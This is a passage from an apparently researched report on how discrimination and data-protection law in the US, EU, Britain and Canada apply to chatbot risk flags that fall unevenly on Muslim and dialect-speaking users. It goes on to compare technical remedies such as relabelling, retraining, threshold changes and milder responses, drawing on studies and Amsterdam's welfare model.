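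|---|---|---|---|
| Title II (US) | Yes | Unsettled | Probably not |
| Section 1981 (US) | No, but it covers ancestry | No | Yes, through the user's contract |
| Unruh Act (California) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Race Equality Directive (EU) | No, only race and ethnic origin | Yes, unless the company can justify it | Probably |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Yes | Yes, unless the company can justify it | Probably |
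| Human rights codes (Canada) | Yes | Yes, unless the company can justify it | Probably |

No court appears to have decided a discrimination claim over an AI company's risk flag, so the table applies rules that courts developed for other businesses.

### The United States

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids religious discrimination in places of public accommodation, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued over anti-Muslim abuse in AOL's chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia dismissed the case, partly because it read Title II as covering only physical places. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that point, or on whether a practice that discriminates unintentionally can violate Title II. A plaintiff who wins under Title II can get an order to stop the practice but no damages.

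Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives people the same right to make and enforce contracts whatever their race, and a paid account is a contract. The statute doesn't cover religion, but the Supreme Court held in *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) that it prohibits discrimination based on ancestry, including Arab ancestry. A user from an Arab family might therefore have a claim that a white convert to Islam would not have.

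She would still have to prove intent, and that she would have kept her account if she had not been Arab. She could not prove this if the flag reacted to phrases that nobody chose for their link to ethnicity. Her case would be only slightly stronger if managers had seen an audit showing the gap and left the software unchanged. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting "because of" an effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

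California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is the most promising American law for the nurse. It applies to all kinds of businesses, covers religion, ancestry and primary language, and sets minimum damages of $4,000. The California Supreme Court applied it to websites in *White v. Square* (2019), when it let a bankruptcy lawyer sue an online payment company whose terms excluded his profession. But outside disability cases, the act requires intentional discrimination. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman sue because Facebook's advertising tools allegedly used age and gender to decide who saw insurance adverts. The AI company in the nurse's case used no field for a protected trait. If it had added login country as a stand-in for ancestry, its position would be closer to Facebook's.

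The company could also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from many lawsuits over other people's content. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a federal court relied on it to dismiss a claim that Facebook had blocked a Sikh group's page because of religion. It is unclear whether Section 230 also covers private chatbot conversations, which nobody publishes.

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing bans on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make this enforcement a low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and private lawsuits continue under laws that allow them. The change matters less for the nurse, because neither Title II nor Section 1981 gave her a clear disparate-impact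 claim even before 2025.

She has probably lost the chance of help from a federal agency. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years. The Commission treated the failure as an unfair business practice and did not have to prove that Rite Aid meant to discriminate. The statute it used still stands, but only the Commission can enforce it, and the present administration is unlikely to bring a similar case over a flag on Muslims. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination even though the state had already repealed it.

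### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that focuses on notices, explanations and human review, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the replacement drops the duties to avoid and report algorithmic discrimination. The new law also drops the requirement for bias audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

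Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, would not help the nurse. It applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services, and expressly excludes "content moderation". Even if a court decided that closing an account is not content moderation, the law doesn't cover access to a chatbot. The repealed act covered much the same areas, so it probably wouldn't have helped her either.

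The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though enforcement may start later. In April 2026, xAI sued over the act this law replaces, mainly on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. A court order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations of either law that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement, or within 14 days after that ruling. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold.

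The attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise isn't binding. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

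### The European Union: ethnicity but not religion

The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000) bans direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in services available to the public. The EU's ban on religious discrimination covers employment but not services. The European Commission proposed closing this gap in 2008, but the change needs the agreement of every member state and has never become law. Some countries go further than EU law. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers religion in mass-market contracts, so a user there could have a religious discrimination claim that EU law alone would not give her.

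Without such a national law, she would have to argue that the flag disadvantages an ethnic group. The leading judgment on proxies, *CHEZ* (2015), concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres in other districts. The company said people in the Roma district tampered with their meters. A non-Roma shopkeeper who worked there complained that she couldn't read hers.

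The EU's Court of Justice held that the directive protected the shopkeeper too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. If the company had chosen the district because most residents were Roma, that would be direct discrimination, even though the rule mentioned only a place. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination unless the company showed that mounting the meters so high was necessary and proportionate.

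A flag that reacts to North African Arabic would disadvantage people of North African origin in a similar way. Under *CHEZ*, a native French speaker flagged for using the dialect she learned from her husband might also be able to complain.

But a weak proxy may not be enough to show discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination, since country of birth alone doesn't determine someone's ethnic origin. A company that added risk points for a login from Morocco could cite that judgment. If it combined the login with Arabic names, dialect and religious phrases, the case would be closer to *CHEZ*, because the court has described ethnicity as combining factors such as language, faith and cultural background.

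The nurse also needs evidence, and the company holds almost all of it. In *Meister* (2012), a case about a job applicant, the Court of Justice held that a company doesn't have to hand over comparative data, but that a judge may count a complete refusal against it.

### What EU data and platform law add

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process data that reveals someone's religion, ethnic origin, health or political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice reads the ban broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation and therefore counted as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying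 to obtain it.

A prayer in a chat log reveals religion more plainly than a partner's name reveals sexual orientation. A company that scans users' chats may therefore be processing sensitive data even before anyone audits the scan. Regulators could not realistically treat every passing "God willing" as a breach, and courts have not settled where the limit lies for chatbots. A company that guesses users' religion from their surnames, even to check whether its flags are fair, is clearly processing sensitive data and needs a legal exception to do so.

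The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Having a person review each flag may not exempt a company from this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A risk score could be treated the same way if reviewers uphold nearly every flag above 95. In another credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. The nurse might learn that her prayers raised her score, but she wouldn't learn how the system scored other people's prayers.

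The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets developers of systems it classes as high-risk process sensitive data to find and correct bias, if no other data, including synthetic data, would do the job. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The high-risk list covers crime prediction for the police but not a private company's checks on its own customers, so the original permission probably doesn't cover a chatbot's radicalization flag. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to systems that aren't high-risk. Unless such an extension is in force, a chatbot company needs explicit consent or another GDPR exception to use sensitive data for bias checks.

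Since February 2025 the act has also banned software that uses only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Flagging a written threat is not that kind of prediction, but a score that combines a user's faith, nationality and tone, with no sign of a plan, comes close to it. It is unclear how far the ban applies to a company acting on its own behalf.

The Digital Services Act could give the nurse a partial remedy for religious discrimination. It requires online services to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms, and EU law counts freedom from religious discrimination among those rights. A company that stores information at users' request, which the act calls hosting, must also tell banned users why it banned them. Storing ChatGPT conversations arguably counts as hosting, but lawyers disagree because the chatbot writes half the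 text.

Search is a clearer case. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a service as a very large search engine. A designated service must assess risks to fundamental rights and pay for an independent audit every year. It is less clear whether those duties would cover flags on private chats that never use search.

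### Great Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination in services on grounds of race or religion. A Muslim user who brought a claim would have to show that the company applied the same rule to everyone, that the rule put Muslims at a particular disadvantage, and that it put her at that disadvantage too. The company would then have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing violence.

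The nurse wouldn't have to explain how the software works. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to prove the reason for the gap, but did have to show that they had suffered the same disadvantage as the group. The nurse would therefore lose if the company proved that it had flagged her for a written threat and not for her prayers.

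Proportionality depends on the alternatives. Suppose the software flags eight dangerous Muslims and 200 harmless ones, and the company could cheaply retrain it to flag the same eight but only 100 harmless ones. The company would struggle to justify keeping the old version. It would have a much stronger defence if retraining meant missing four of the eight. The act also has an exception for proportionate measures to safeguard national security, which the company might invoke for a terrorism flag.

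The nurse would find it harder to claim direct discrimination, which the company generally couldn't justify. British courts treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only if the proxy matches the protected trait almost exactly. People of any faith can write about Ramadan, so penalizing users for the word would probably count as indirect discrimination.

### Canada and Bill C-34

Provincial human rights codes in Canada ban religious discrimination in services, and a federal act does the same for federally regulated businesses. In a 1985 case about a shop worker whose faith forbade her to work on Saturdays, the Supreme Court of Canada held that claimants don't need to prove intent to discriminate. A nurse in Vancouver could rely on the same principle. The AI company would have to justify its rule and show that it couldn't reasonably avoid the harm to her.

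Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would add rules for large chatbots. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, and it hasn't become law. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the parliamentary committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) addresses discrimination only in its social media provisions. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would judge whether a social media company's safety measures were adequate, and would have to consider whether they "are designed or implemented in a manner that is discriminatory". The grounds include religion and ethnic origin, and the company would have to address discrimination in its published safety plan. The bill's chatbot duties contain no such factor.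 A company could therefore meet them with software that interrupts Muslims twice as often as it should, although the human rights codes would still apply.

The chatbot duties also lack a limit that applies to social media companies, which don't have to adopt safety measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes this limit as if it covered every regulated service, but the bill applies it only to social media measures and age checks.

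The bill would require a chatbot to break off a conversation at once if the user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a service where they could talk to a person. It doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, but a chatbot can't comply unless software detects such statements. If the software misread a devout user's talk of martyrdom as a threat, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation before anyone could ask what she meant.

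Companies would also have to tell the regulator what criteria, "if any", they use to decide when to notify the police. They would report how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version of the plan would leave out the circumstances and any trade secrets. It would still reveal more than OpenAI did in October, when it gave one worldwide total and didn't name the agencies. But the bill doesn't require a breakdown by religion or ethnicity.

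Under the bill, approved researchers could request some of the data behind these plans, but not the conversations themselves. The company also couldn't give them the circumstances of police notifications. Researchers could therefore count referrals, but they couldn't check whether reviewers had mistaken a prayer for a threat.

The regulator could fill some of these gaps. It must consider equality and privacy rights when it writes regulations and guidelines, and regulations can add to what a safety plan must contain. Parliament could also copy the discrimination factor from the social media duty into the chatbot duty. The debate has focused on other subjects. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) describes testimony about the ban on accounts for under-16s, the many details left to regulation, and online hate. MediaPolicy.ca's account of the hearings doesn't mention any discussion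 of whom a chatbot's safety measures might wrongly affect.

### The pressure to report

A company faces a more visible legal risk when it misses an attacker than when it wrongly reports a Muslim nurse. British Columbia is already suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, while the nurse may never learn that other Muslims who posed no threat were also flagged.

American law does not generally require a company to report a customer's threats, although a company that stores customers' messages may disclose them in an emergency that threatens someone's life. In Britain, people commit an offence if they believe they have information that could help prevent an act of terrorism and withhold it from the police without a reasonable excuse. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to tell the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.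 This duty applies to chatbot companies if saving users' conversations counts as hosting.

Canada's bill would require the regulator to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury. OpenAI's public standard is an "imminent and credible risk". The bill's standard is much easier to meet, because a reviewer could suspect a risk without seeing any sign of a plan.

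The guidelines wouldn't make reporting compulsory, but a company that ignored them would have to explain itself after an attack. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* puts the bill's maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and its maximum criminal fine for the most serious offences at $20 million or 5%. A company that feared blame and fines would probably interrupt and report more people. Without the discrimination factor, nothing in the chatbot duties would discourage this as directly.

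### Collecting data to prove the flags are fair

To justify a flag in Britain or the EU, a company needs to know how the flag affects each group, but data protection law makes it hard to record who belongs to which group. Of the places discussed here, Britain resolves this conflict best. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to check whether groups are treated equally. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular people, and anyone can tell them in writing to stop using their data. A British company could therefore label a limited sample of flagged users, compare the rates and delete the labels, but it couldn't consult a label when deciding whether to close an account.

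The GDPR itself contains no equally broad permission. A company in the EU could ask a sample of users for explicit consent, but this would leave out everyone who refused. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Colorado requires consent for data that reveals religious belief or ethnic origin, while California gives people a right to limit how companies use such data.

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by first running matched-pair tests on invented messages, which contain nobody's personal data. If a test shows that including a prayer in a message raises its risk score, the company cannot use data protection law as an excuse for leaving the flag unchanged.

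### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Suppose the company finds that devotional phrases add about ten points to harmless Muslim users' scores. It could try to cancel the error by flagging Muslims at 90 and everyone else at 80. A Christian who scored 85 would then be flagged, while a Muslim with the same score would not.

This would turn an unintended difference into a deliberate one. In Britain, the Christian could claim direct discrimination. The Equality Act allows some proportionate steps to help a disadvantaged group, but relying on that exception here would be risky, because no court appears to have applied it to anything similar. In California, the company would have supplied the proof of intent that the nurse lacked. The company would also need to record every user's religion, which would be very hard to justify under the GDPR. Flagging Muslims at 70 because managers thought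 them more dangerous would be even harder to defend.

The legality of a separate threshold for a language is less clear. If the classifier is inaccurate in Arabic, the company could require a higher score, or a second review, before flagging an Arabic message. That rule would be based on the software's error rate, not the user's ethnicity, and an Egyptian who wrote in English would get the ordinary threshold. The company would still need evidence to justify treating the languages differently, especially in California, where primary language is a protected trait.

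Correcting the score for everyone is legally safer. The company could retrain the classifier on more examples of harmless sermons and condolences and keep a single threshold of 80. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had passed, and the US Supreme Court ruled that this unlawfully discriminated against those who had passed. But the court said that an employer may consider fairness to every race while designing a test. The case concerned employment, and no court appears to have extended it to chatbots. By the court's reasoning, a company that repairs its classifier before using it is in a stronger position than one that adjusts individual users' results by religion afterwards.

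## What to change when a flag falls unevenly on a group

Correcting a classifier for everyone is often legally safer than treating groups differently, and it can also protect people better. The invented company wrongly flags 200 harmless people in group B, twice the rate in group A, and catches 8 of group B's 10 dangerous people. It could raise the threshold for group B until it wrongly flags only 100, but it would then catch only 6. If it instead found that the people who labelled its training data had misread group B's dialect, it could correct the labels and retrain the classifier. It might then wrongly flag only 100 people and still catch 8.

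The table compares these repairs with two broader ones, on the assumption that a higher threshold would have the same effect in groups A and B.

| Change | Harmless people flagged, A | Harmless people flagged, B | Dangerous people caught, A (of 90) | Dangerous people caught, B (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 200 | 72 | 8 |
| Better labels | 900 | 100 | 72 | 8 |
| Higher threshold for B only | 900 | 100 | 72 | 6 |
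| Higher threshold for everyone | 450 | 100 | 54 | 6 |
| No flag at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold for group B spares 50 harmless people for each additional dangerous person missed. Raising it for everyone spares about 28 per additional miss, and dropping the flag spares about 14. Improving the labels spares 100 harmless people without missing any more dangerous ones. The company should look for a mistake it can correct before deciding how many dangerous people it is willing to miss. It first has to find the stage where the gap between groups appears, then check whether the signal causing the gap predicts harm within each group.

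### Where the gap opens

A gap between groups can arise before the classifier scores anything. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a classifier for harmful TikTok videos from its published description and checked three stages of it using 790 clips, most of them in Vietnamese or English.

At the last stage, the classifier wrongly flagged 16.7% of harmless clips whose language the software couldn't identify, compared with 8.7% of harmless English clips. But these groups contained only 12 and 46 clips, so a statistical test had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap that size.

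The evidence was better at the first stage, where the researchers could use all 790 clips. The classifier read only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's speech and on-screen text. Its software splits Vietnamese into more pieces than English, so the median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and the median English clip kept 76%, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant. Subasi and Chudziak did not test whether a longer limit would change any flags, so the lost text may not have led to unfair decisions.

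A chatbot company should check early on whether its software cuts off or badly translates messages in some languages. If the end of a long Hindi conversation never reaches the classifier, better labels won't help. An engineer could change a text length limit in an afternoon, while fixing a bias inside the model requires retraining.

Matched pairs can also show whether a gap arises in the classifier or later, in review. If the version in dialect scores higher, the classifier needs repair. If both versions score the same but reviewers uphold more flags on one of them, retraining the classifier won't fix the gap.

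### Whether the signal predicts harm within each group

Suppose, unlike in the original example, that 2 in 100,000 people in group B are dangerous, compared with 1 in 100,000 in group A. Half of group B uses a certain devotional phrase, and so does 1% of group A. Across the whole service, people who use the phrase are about 1.8 times as likely to be dangerous as people who don't, but only because they are more likely to belong to group B. Within group B, the risk is 2 in 100,000 whether or not someone uses the phrase, and within group A it is 1 in 100,000 either way.

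A company that raises users' risk scores for a phrase common in their group treats them as more suspicious because of what other members of the group do. But someone who asks how to get a rifle past the guards at a particular church is a cause for concern whichever group they belong to.

A signal can also work for one group but not another, as the use of "I" and "me" did in the study of depression on Facebook. The company would then need different signals for the second group and more examples from it.

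When a group has only 10 or 20 dangerous people, the company can't measure these rates directly. It can instead ask people who know the dialect or faith to judge which messages in a larger set contain real threats, then check whether the signal matches their judgements before choosing a repair.

| What the company finds | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The software cuts off or garbles one group's messages | Repair the input |
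| Labellers marked the group's harmless messages as harmful | Relabel and retrain |
| The labels are right, but there are few harmless examples from the group | Add such examples |
| A signal does not predict harm within any group | Stop using it |
| The company's definition of harm includes beliefs | Narrow the definition |
| The cause is unknown, or the repair will take months | Use a milder response or suspend the flag |

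### Better labels

Changing the instructions to raters costs very little. When Sap and colleagues told raters to consider the dialect or the writer's likely race, fewer said that tweets in African American English could offend someone. Most of the shift was to "no" rather than "maybe". The share who answered "no" rose from 32% to 44% with the dialect instruction and to 41% with the race instruction. The race instruction also reduced the share who were offended themselves from 27% to 18%, while the dialect instruction had no clear effect on this.

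*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested training a classifier on corrected labels. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into the English typical of white users. If raters had marked a tweet as toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels and agreed with 84% of the 50 changes they checked by hand.

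The retrained classifier wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in the dialect, down from 16.8%. Its overall score for detecting toxic tweets fell from 92.3 to 91.6 out of 100. Some of that drop may not be real, because the test labels contained the same kind of mistakes.

Retraining the classifier narrowed the gap between Black and white users less than the gap between dialects. The original classifier flagged tweets from self-identified Black users 1.74 times as often as those from self-identified white users, and the retrained one flagged them 1.53 times as often. Zhou and colleagues warn against using automatic rewriting in real products and recommend hiring people who speak the dialect.

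Giving Sap's instruction to a language model instead of a human rater might save money, but it could also increase bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models became more biased when told which dialect a tweet was in. The models also rated tweets in African American English as more aggressive, which would be a serious problem in a model that labels threats.

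Labellers from the affected group will disagree with each other, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs. The company could keep these disagreements in its training data as signs of uncertainty, instead of letting a majority vote label disputed cases as definite threats. Chance and colleagues also had annotators judge each post twice, as if written by an insider and then by an outsider. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgements that assumed an outsider.

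These experiments concern dialect and offensive language. For religious messages, the company would need labellers who can tell a condolence from a pledge to a militant group. Their labels would probably reduce mistaken flags, but the company would have to test this itself.

### Adding examples and removing signals

If the labels are correct but harmless examples are scarce, adding more of them is usually the easiest fix, while making a model ignore a signal is harder. Adding harmless examples worked for identity words in Dixon and colleagues' classifier and for dialect in Kim and colleagues' image filter.

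Zhou and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from relying on swear words. They trained it alongside a simple model that was given only those words, so that the main classifier would learn from the rest of each tweet, and then discarded the simple model. The classifier wrongly flagged 44% of harmless tweets with swear words, down from 65%. But it also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority, up from 10%, and its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

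*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* describes a model trained to detect abuse without relying on dialect. One part of the model converted each tweet into numbers, and a second part, the adversary, predicted the dialect from those numbers. The researchers rewarded the first part for detecting abuse while keeping the adversary's predictions no better than chance. In one dataset, this reduced the share of harmless dialect tweets flagged as abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

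Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to hide dialect from a second model called the adversary, didn't work on another dataset. The share of harmless dialect tweets wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 43%. Raters had marked 97% of the dialect tweets in that dataset as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to test on. The adversary could also still detect much of the dialect. When the researchers continued training to remove more of it, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse.

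*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models and measured stereotypes about race, religion, gender and profession. Reducing one kind of bias often increased another, and most runs made the model significantly worse overall. The experiment did not involve flags, but a company that corrects a bias against one dialect should still rerun its tests for other dialects and for religious language.

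### Retraining with a fairness constraint

A company can also build fairness into the training target. Ordinary training minimises the classifier's errors. With a fairness constraint, the company might minimise:

errors + *λ* × |false positive rate in A − false positive rate in B|

A larger *λ* penalizes the gap between the groups more heavily, but the formula doesn't specify how to close it. The software could close the gap by wrongly flagging another 900 harmless people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and objects that it harms the better-served group only to achieve parity.

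The invented company should instead set limits in advance. It could minimise group B's false positive rate while keeping group A's at or below 0.01% and the detection rate at or above 80% in both groups. If no version of the software meets these limits, the company knows that closing the gap will hurt someone.

Another option is to retrain the model using pairs of messages that mean the same thing. *Side-by-side Comparison* proposes training a model to give a tweet in African American English the score it gave the standard English version. This specifies which score should change, but if the standard English score is wrong, both versions will get the wrong score.

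### Amsterdam's welfare model

A fix for an uneven flag can pass its tests and still fail in use. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications fraud investigators should examine. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, including assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations.

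Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses a test, with no consequences for applicants, in which the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

The city corrected this by reweighting the training data, changing how much each past case counts. Suppose investigators had found errors in 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups contribute 50 cases with errors. Swapping the weights for the error-free applications gives 50 of those in each group too. Nationality then no longer predicts errors in the training data, so the model is less likely to learn proxies for it.

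The reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In its public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam said the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023.

Amsterdam's welfare model was biased against men and non-Dutch applicants before the correction, but in the pilot the bias was reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair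 Welfare AI* (2025).

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. That difference could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged the wrong groups. Chance may have contributed, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

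The correction also had drawbacks that the city's main measure did not show. Lighthouse Reports found that it made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked for bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women.

An AI company that retrains its classifier should therefore test it on new conversations, check how it treats groups the retraining was not meant to help, and decide in advance what result would make the company stop. The company's task is harder than Amsterdam's, because an error on a welfare form is easier to confirm than a planned attack.

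### Narrowing the definition

Even a classifier with perfect labels will flag harmless believers if the company uses it to detect "extreme religious views". The company can instead have it look for threats, chosen targets and preparation for violence. It would then flag "I'll be outside their synagogue on Friday with the gun" but not "God will punish them".

Sabadin and colleagues argue that what someone is doing in a message, such as demanding money or planning an attack, can be recognised across languages more easily than particular words, whereas a list of suspicious English words doesn't transfer well. They present this as an untested hypothesis, because nobody has built the test messages needed for many of these harms.

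A narrower definition can also miss people who hide their plans, whom OpenAI's looser referral criteria are meant to catch. A company can address this by using different definitions for different responses. A proposal from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911*, would reserve reports to the government for credible, specific and imminent threats that a person has reviewed. Companies would decide how to handle messages that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct people in crisis to the 988 helpline.

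When a language model applies the definition, editing its instructions may not be enough to narrow it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested a similar change on 300 posts containing slurs that some people have reclaimed. They told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language did not break its rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

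The new sentence made ShieldGemma better at identifying reclaimed uses, mainly because the model had flagged too many posts before. Chance and Chang conclude that the model didn't get better at telling reclaimed uses from abuse and became more likely to miss real abuse. Adding the sentence therefore had much the same effect as raising the threshold for a flag.

Added definitions had different effects on other models. Most of Gemma 2's changed verdicts were corrections, while most of Llama 3's were new mistakes. The models also repeated words from the new definitions in their explanations, even when their verdicts were wrong. A company should therefore compare verdicts on paired messages, such as a prayer and a threat with similar vocabulary, instead of trusting explanations that mention the new policy.

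A narrower definition also doesn't repair a classifier that mistakes harmless dialect for a threat.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold for everyone spares harmless people in every group, but it may not narrow the ratio between groups. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six corrections to a model that flags students at risk of not finishing their course, using 168,550 records from a college in Ontario. One correction, a single new threshold for everyone, reduced the share of men flagged from 23.0% to 20.4% and the share of women from 12.2% to 10.3%. The gap narrowed from 10.8 to 10.1 percentage points, but the ratio of the men's rate to the women's rose from 1.9 to 2.0.

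Raising the threshold can increase the ratio between two groups' wrongful flag rates whenever one group's scores are slightly too high. In the earlier example of a dialect that adds 2 points to a harmless message, raising the threshold from 50 to 65 would cut wrongful flags from 3.1% to 0.21% in the dialect and from 2.3% to 0.13% in standard English, so the ratio would rise from 1.4 to 1.5. A company may still prefer the higher threshold because it would wrongly flag far fewer people in both groups.

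Separate thresholds can close the gap more exactly, but besides their legal risks, they can leave a group less protected. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers. If group B's attackers mostly target other members of group B, the two additional attackers the invented company misses endanger the people it was trying to help.

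McConvey and colleagues also tested a correction that made flag rates more equal by using separate thresholds to flag about half of the students in every group as at risk. Among students who would have succeeded, the share wrongly flagged rose from 8% to 37% for domestic students and from 2% to 50% for international students.

Two other corrections widened a gap because they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the original model flagged them less often than domestic students. One correction lowered their flag rate from 8.4% to 7.9% and raised the rate for domestic students from 24.4% to 28.7%. An AI company could make the same mistake if it adjusted its flags to help a small language group without first measuring whether the errors favored or disadvantaged that group.

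### A milder response, or none

While a company fixes the flag, it can keep the score and change how it responds to flagged users. In group B, 200 of the 208 flagged people are harmless, so banning them all would be hard to defend. The chatbot could instead ask what the person meant. Someone planning to criticise a colleague would lose only a few seconds, though someone planning an attack could lie.

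A milder response to flags doesn't remove the bias, and it can still lead to severe responses later. If mistaken flags end one group's chats twice as often, its members will sooner reach the point at which OpenAI may pause an account. The company should not count these flags against the user later, or lower the threshold for flagging just because each flag now does less harm.

The company could also hold back only the flags to which its classifier assigns low confidence. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that this works fairly only if the confidence scores are equally reliable for every group. If the classifier wrongly flags a dialect message with 95% confidence, the flag will still go through, so the people who most need the protection won't get it.

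If a flag leads to bans or police referrals and the company can't explain the gap between groups, it should suspend those bans and referrals. It can keep scoring messages and compare the scores with expert judgements, as Amsterdam did before its pilot. It also has to check what replaces the flag. When Amsterdam stopped using its model, it returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A company that replaced its classifier with reports from other users could likewise end up acting on those users' prejudices.

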